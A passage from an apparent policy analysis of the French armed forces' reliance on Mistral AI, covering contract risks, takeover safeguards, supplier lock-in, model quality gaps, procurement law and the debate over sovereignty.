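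The deal is large for a company of Mistral's size. Johan Bergqvist, the chief financial officer, told Reuters in September that Mistral was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. As a hypothetical example, if Microsoft paid $3 billion over five years, that would be $600 million a year. Mensch declined to give the terms, so the real amount and duration could be quite different.

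The armed forces benefit when a large customer commits early, because Mistral can then more easily borrow, build data centres and train better models. But if Mistral had built for Microsoft's needs and Microsoft did not renew its contract, Mistral would still have the debts and the electricity contracts. It might then cut research or look for a buyer.

French public bodies matter less to Mistral as customers. Mensch estimated from memory that public orders made up 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue, and French public orders 10 percent. Mistral could probably survive losing the ministry's business, which would not be enough to sustain the company on its own.

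Mistral also depends on partners for buildings, transformers and cooling, though it buys and connects the servers itself, according to Mensch. One partner, the American company Digital Realty, is to host a Mistral computing cluster on its Paris campus, according to *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* (Alsop, 2026). These arrangements could affect the ministry's service if Mistral hosted the models, but not if the ministry ran them itself.

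### Blocking a takeover

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral turns down offers to buy it and hopes to list on the stock market eventually. Bergqvist said in September that the company was not discussing a listing. These statements do not bind future shareholders.

The State has a stronger safeguard in its control of foreign investment in sensitive companies, which a witness mentioned to the Assemblée nationale at another hearing. A foreign buyer needs the economy minister's permission to take control of a company that does sensitive work for national defence. An investor from outside Europe also needs permission to exceed 25 percent of the voting rights, or 10 percent if the company is listed. The minister can refuse or impose conditions, and a purchase without permission is void. Mistral's defence contracts very probably bring it under these rules.

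In 2020 France used this power to block the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for military night-vision equipment. But in 2014 it let General Electric buy most of Alstom's energy business, including turbines for nuclear power stations. The state-owned electricity company EDF later bought back much of the nuclear part. A minister who thinks Mistral needs money more than it needs French owners might make a similar choice.

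A rival could also get Mistral's staff and models without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid to license its models. Investment controls would not stop Mistral's best researchers from resigning. The ministry would keep any weights it was entitled to, but it would lose the people who know how to improve them.

### Getting locked in

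Even with stable French ownership, the forces could become too dependent on Mistral. Staff get used to a product, and engineers build other software around it. After a few years, changing supplier might mean retraining dozens of adapters and repeating every security check, so Mistral could raise its prices with little risk of losing the contract.

The ministry can make it easier to switch from Mistral to another supplier. Cleaned training documents, example answers and test questions can be used with another company's model, so the ministry should own them and store them in ordinary formats. AMIAD could also run the same tests on rival models each year. Other models have downloadable weights, but many of the good ones are American or Chinese and would need careful checking before being used on a military network.

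To address a related problem with weapons, France's arms procurement agency, the DGA, has started a sweeping review of its contract clauses to impose open architectures, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026), from 2 November. An open architecture has documented connections that let one company's software work inside another company's system. A frigate's combat system might then accept a sonar-analysis model from a start-up or from AMIAD, without the ship's original supplier having to agree or do the work.

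This could help Mistral get its models into equipment made by large defence companies such as Thales. The same clauses would also make Mistral's models easier to replace if the DGA applied them to AI suppliers. The DGA has not announced a final text, and new clauses would not automatically change a framework agreement signed in 2025.

### How far behind are Mistral's models?

In late October 2026, Mistral Large 4 scored less than half as much as the leading Google and Anthropic models on Artificial Analysis's general index, the best recent independent comparison. The index combines results from many tests, so this does not mean that Large 4 is less than half as useful. All of these models may do equally well on an easy task.

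Mistral Medium 3.5 beats models several times its size on popular coding tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026). That is useful to a ministry with few chips, but it does not show that the model is close to the best American ones.

Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. Suppose a model has to complete 20 steps to check a logistics plan, and one mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish correctly in 82 percent of cases. At 95 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent. A staff using the weaker model would have to check much more of its output and might save no time.

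A gap in model quality could do the most damage in cyber defence, because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw in French software first. Mensch told the inquiry that nobody could contemplate letting Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for finding such flaws, scan the French army's code. He said that Mistral's models could discover every vulnerability publicly credited to Mythos. Mistral has an obvious interest in that claim, and a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced it. A fairer test would use code whose flaws neither company had seen.

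The comparison hardly matters for much office work, because a better American model is no help if security rules forbid using it on the document. The index is also of little use for judging small models on drones, where speed and power use matter more than general knowledge.

If the forces need the strongest models for some work, they could use American ones on unclassified data and keep Mistral's for the rest. This would improve quality but create another dependence, and access can end quickly, as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. Fine-tuning may bring Mistral's models closer to the American ones on familiar military tasks, but in the Korean tests, the larger general model still outperformed the fine-tuned military one.

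### Defence AI as an essential security interest

On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, designated defence AI an essential security interest. The ministry explained that ordinary procurement struggles to combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers (Ministère des Armées, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). The designation lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures that EU law allows. Vautrin said that some purchases would take weeks instead of months. AMIAD is to carry out the decision.

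The release defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow "the use or suppression of force". An assistant that summarises leave requests falls outside this definition, even if all its users are soldiers. The reported uses of Mistral's and the ministry's AI can be classified by the same definition, though the ministry has not published its own classification of any of them.

| Use | Within the definition? | Reason |
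|---|---|---|
| GenIAl answering a question about pay | No | It has no part in using force |
| Drafting an arms contract | Probably not | The contract concerns weapons, but the drafting software does not operate them |
| Planning a naval mission | Uncertain | It depends on how closely the software is tied to ships' combat systems |
| Controlling Pendragon's combat robots | Yes | The AI is part of a system meant for combat |

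Vautrin's description was broader. She said the decision was crucial for cybersecurity, intelligence and preparing forces, and some of that work involves no weapon system. The ministry might therefore interpret its definition broadly, for example by treating an intelligence tool as part of the system that selects targets.

European law would make it hard to extend the definition to office software. The relevant exception is probably Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets states protect essential security interests connected with arms and war material, but forbids them to distort competition in products not intended for specifically military purposes. Banks and town halls also buy general writing assistants, so a rival supplier could reasonably object if the ministry bought one without a competitive tender.

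The ministry can still order administrative tools through the existing framework agreement if they fall within its scope. The designation matters more for later contracts. It could reduce reliance on Mistral by bringing in start-ups faster, which Vautrin said was one of its aims. But if the ministry is buying quickly, it may also choose the company it already knows best.

The release also says that the ministry must control the dependencies it accepts. That is a more modest aim than having none.

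### Arcadia and European money

France has also tried to share the cost of military AI with its neighbours. Arcadia, a French command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, is intended to help commanders direct their forces. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported on 14 October that Arcadia had failed to obtain European funding. The shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries, but the project was considered too French "for the time being".

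That wording allows for another attempt. To succeed, France would probably have to give foreign partners more of the work and more say over the design. It would then depend on them too, though they would be EU members that also had something to lose if the project failed. Without European money, France can pay for more of Arcadia itself or build less of it. No public information connects the programme to Mistral's framework agreement.

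### Managed dependence or independence

The RSIS analysts argue that France should not try to make everything itself. In their April 2026 commentary, they describe its policy as "bounded sovereignty", in which the armed forces control their data and operations but accept foreign hardware. They cite GenIAl, the ministry's office assistant, which had passed 100,000 users. They conclude that France can probably achieve operational autonomy this way, but that its weak position in capital markets, advanced chips and computing infrastructure makes full technological independence unlikely.

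The National Assembly inquiry adopted its report in July 2026 after hearing 112 people, including Mensch. It described France as "vassalised" by American technology companies and made 18 recommendations, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, wants an independent French and European model built on digital commons, meaning software and other resources that everyone can use and improve. In *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, she argues that effective alternatives already exist and that France needs strong regulation as well as a strong industry.

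That case is convincing for software, because the ministry could run an openly licensed model with open-source tools and hire people to maintain both. It is much weaker for chips. RSIS puts planned French spending on defence AI at $2.3 billion by the end of the 2024–2030 military budget law, while a single factory for the most advanced chips can cost $20 billion. The factory would also need foreign equipment and enough customers to keep it busy.

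France has tried to reduce this dependence before. After the American refusal in the 1960s, President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul to create a national computer industry. Within ten years, the company at its centre had merged into a group partly owned by the American firm Honeywell.

Mensch shares Chatelain's fear that France will become a vassal state, but he told the inquiry that new rules tend to favour large American companies, which can afford the lawyers. He sees sovereignty as bargaining power. A country that exports technology can withhold it when another country threatens to cut off supplies. Europe's best example is ASML, because every maker of the most advanced chips needs its machines. But the Dutch government controls ASML's export licences, and some key parts of the machines come from the United States, so France could not use that power by itself.

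Managed dependence is the more realistic choice for the armed forces, but a ministry can easily claim to be managing a dependence that it is merely tolerating. The ministry could show the difference by setting a target, such as running essential AI services for three years without new foreign hardware or support. It could then buy enough spares, train its own repair staff and rehearse a cut-off. It has not published such a target.
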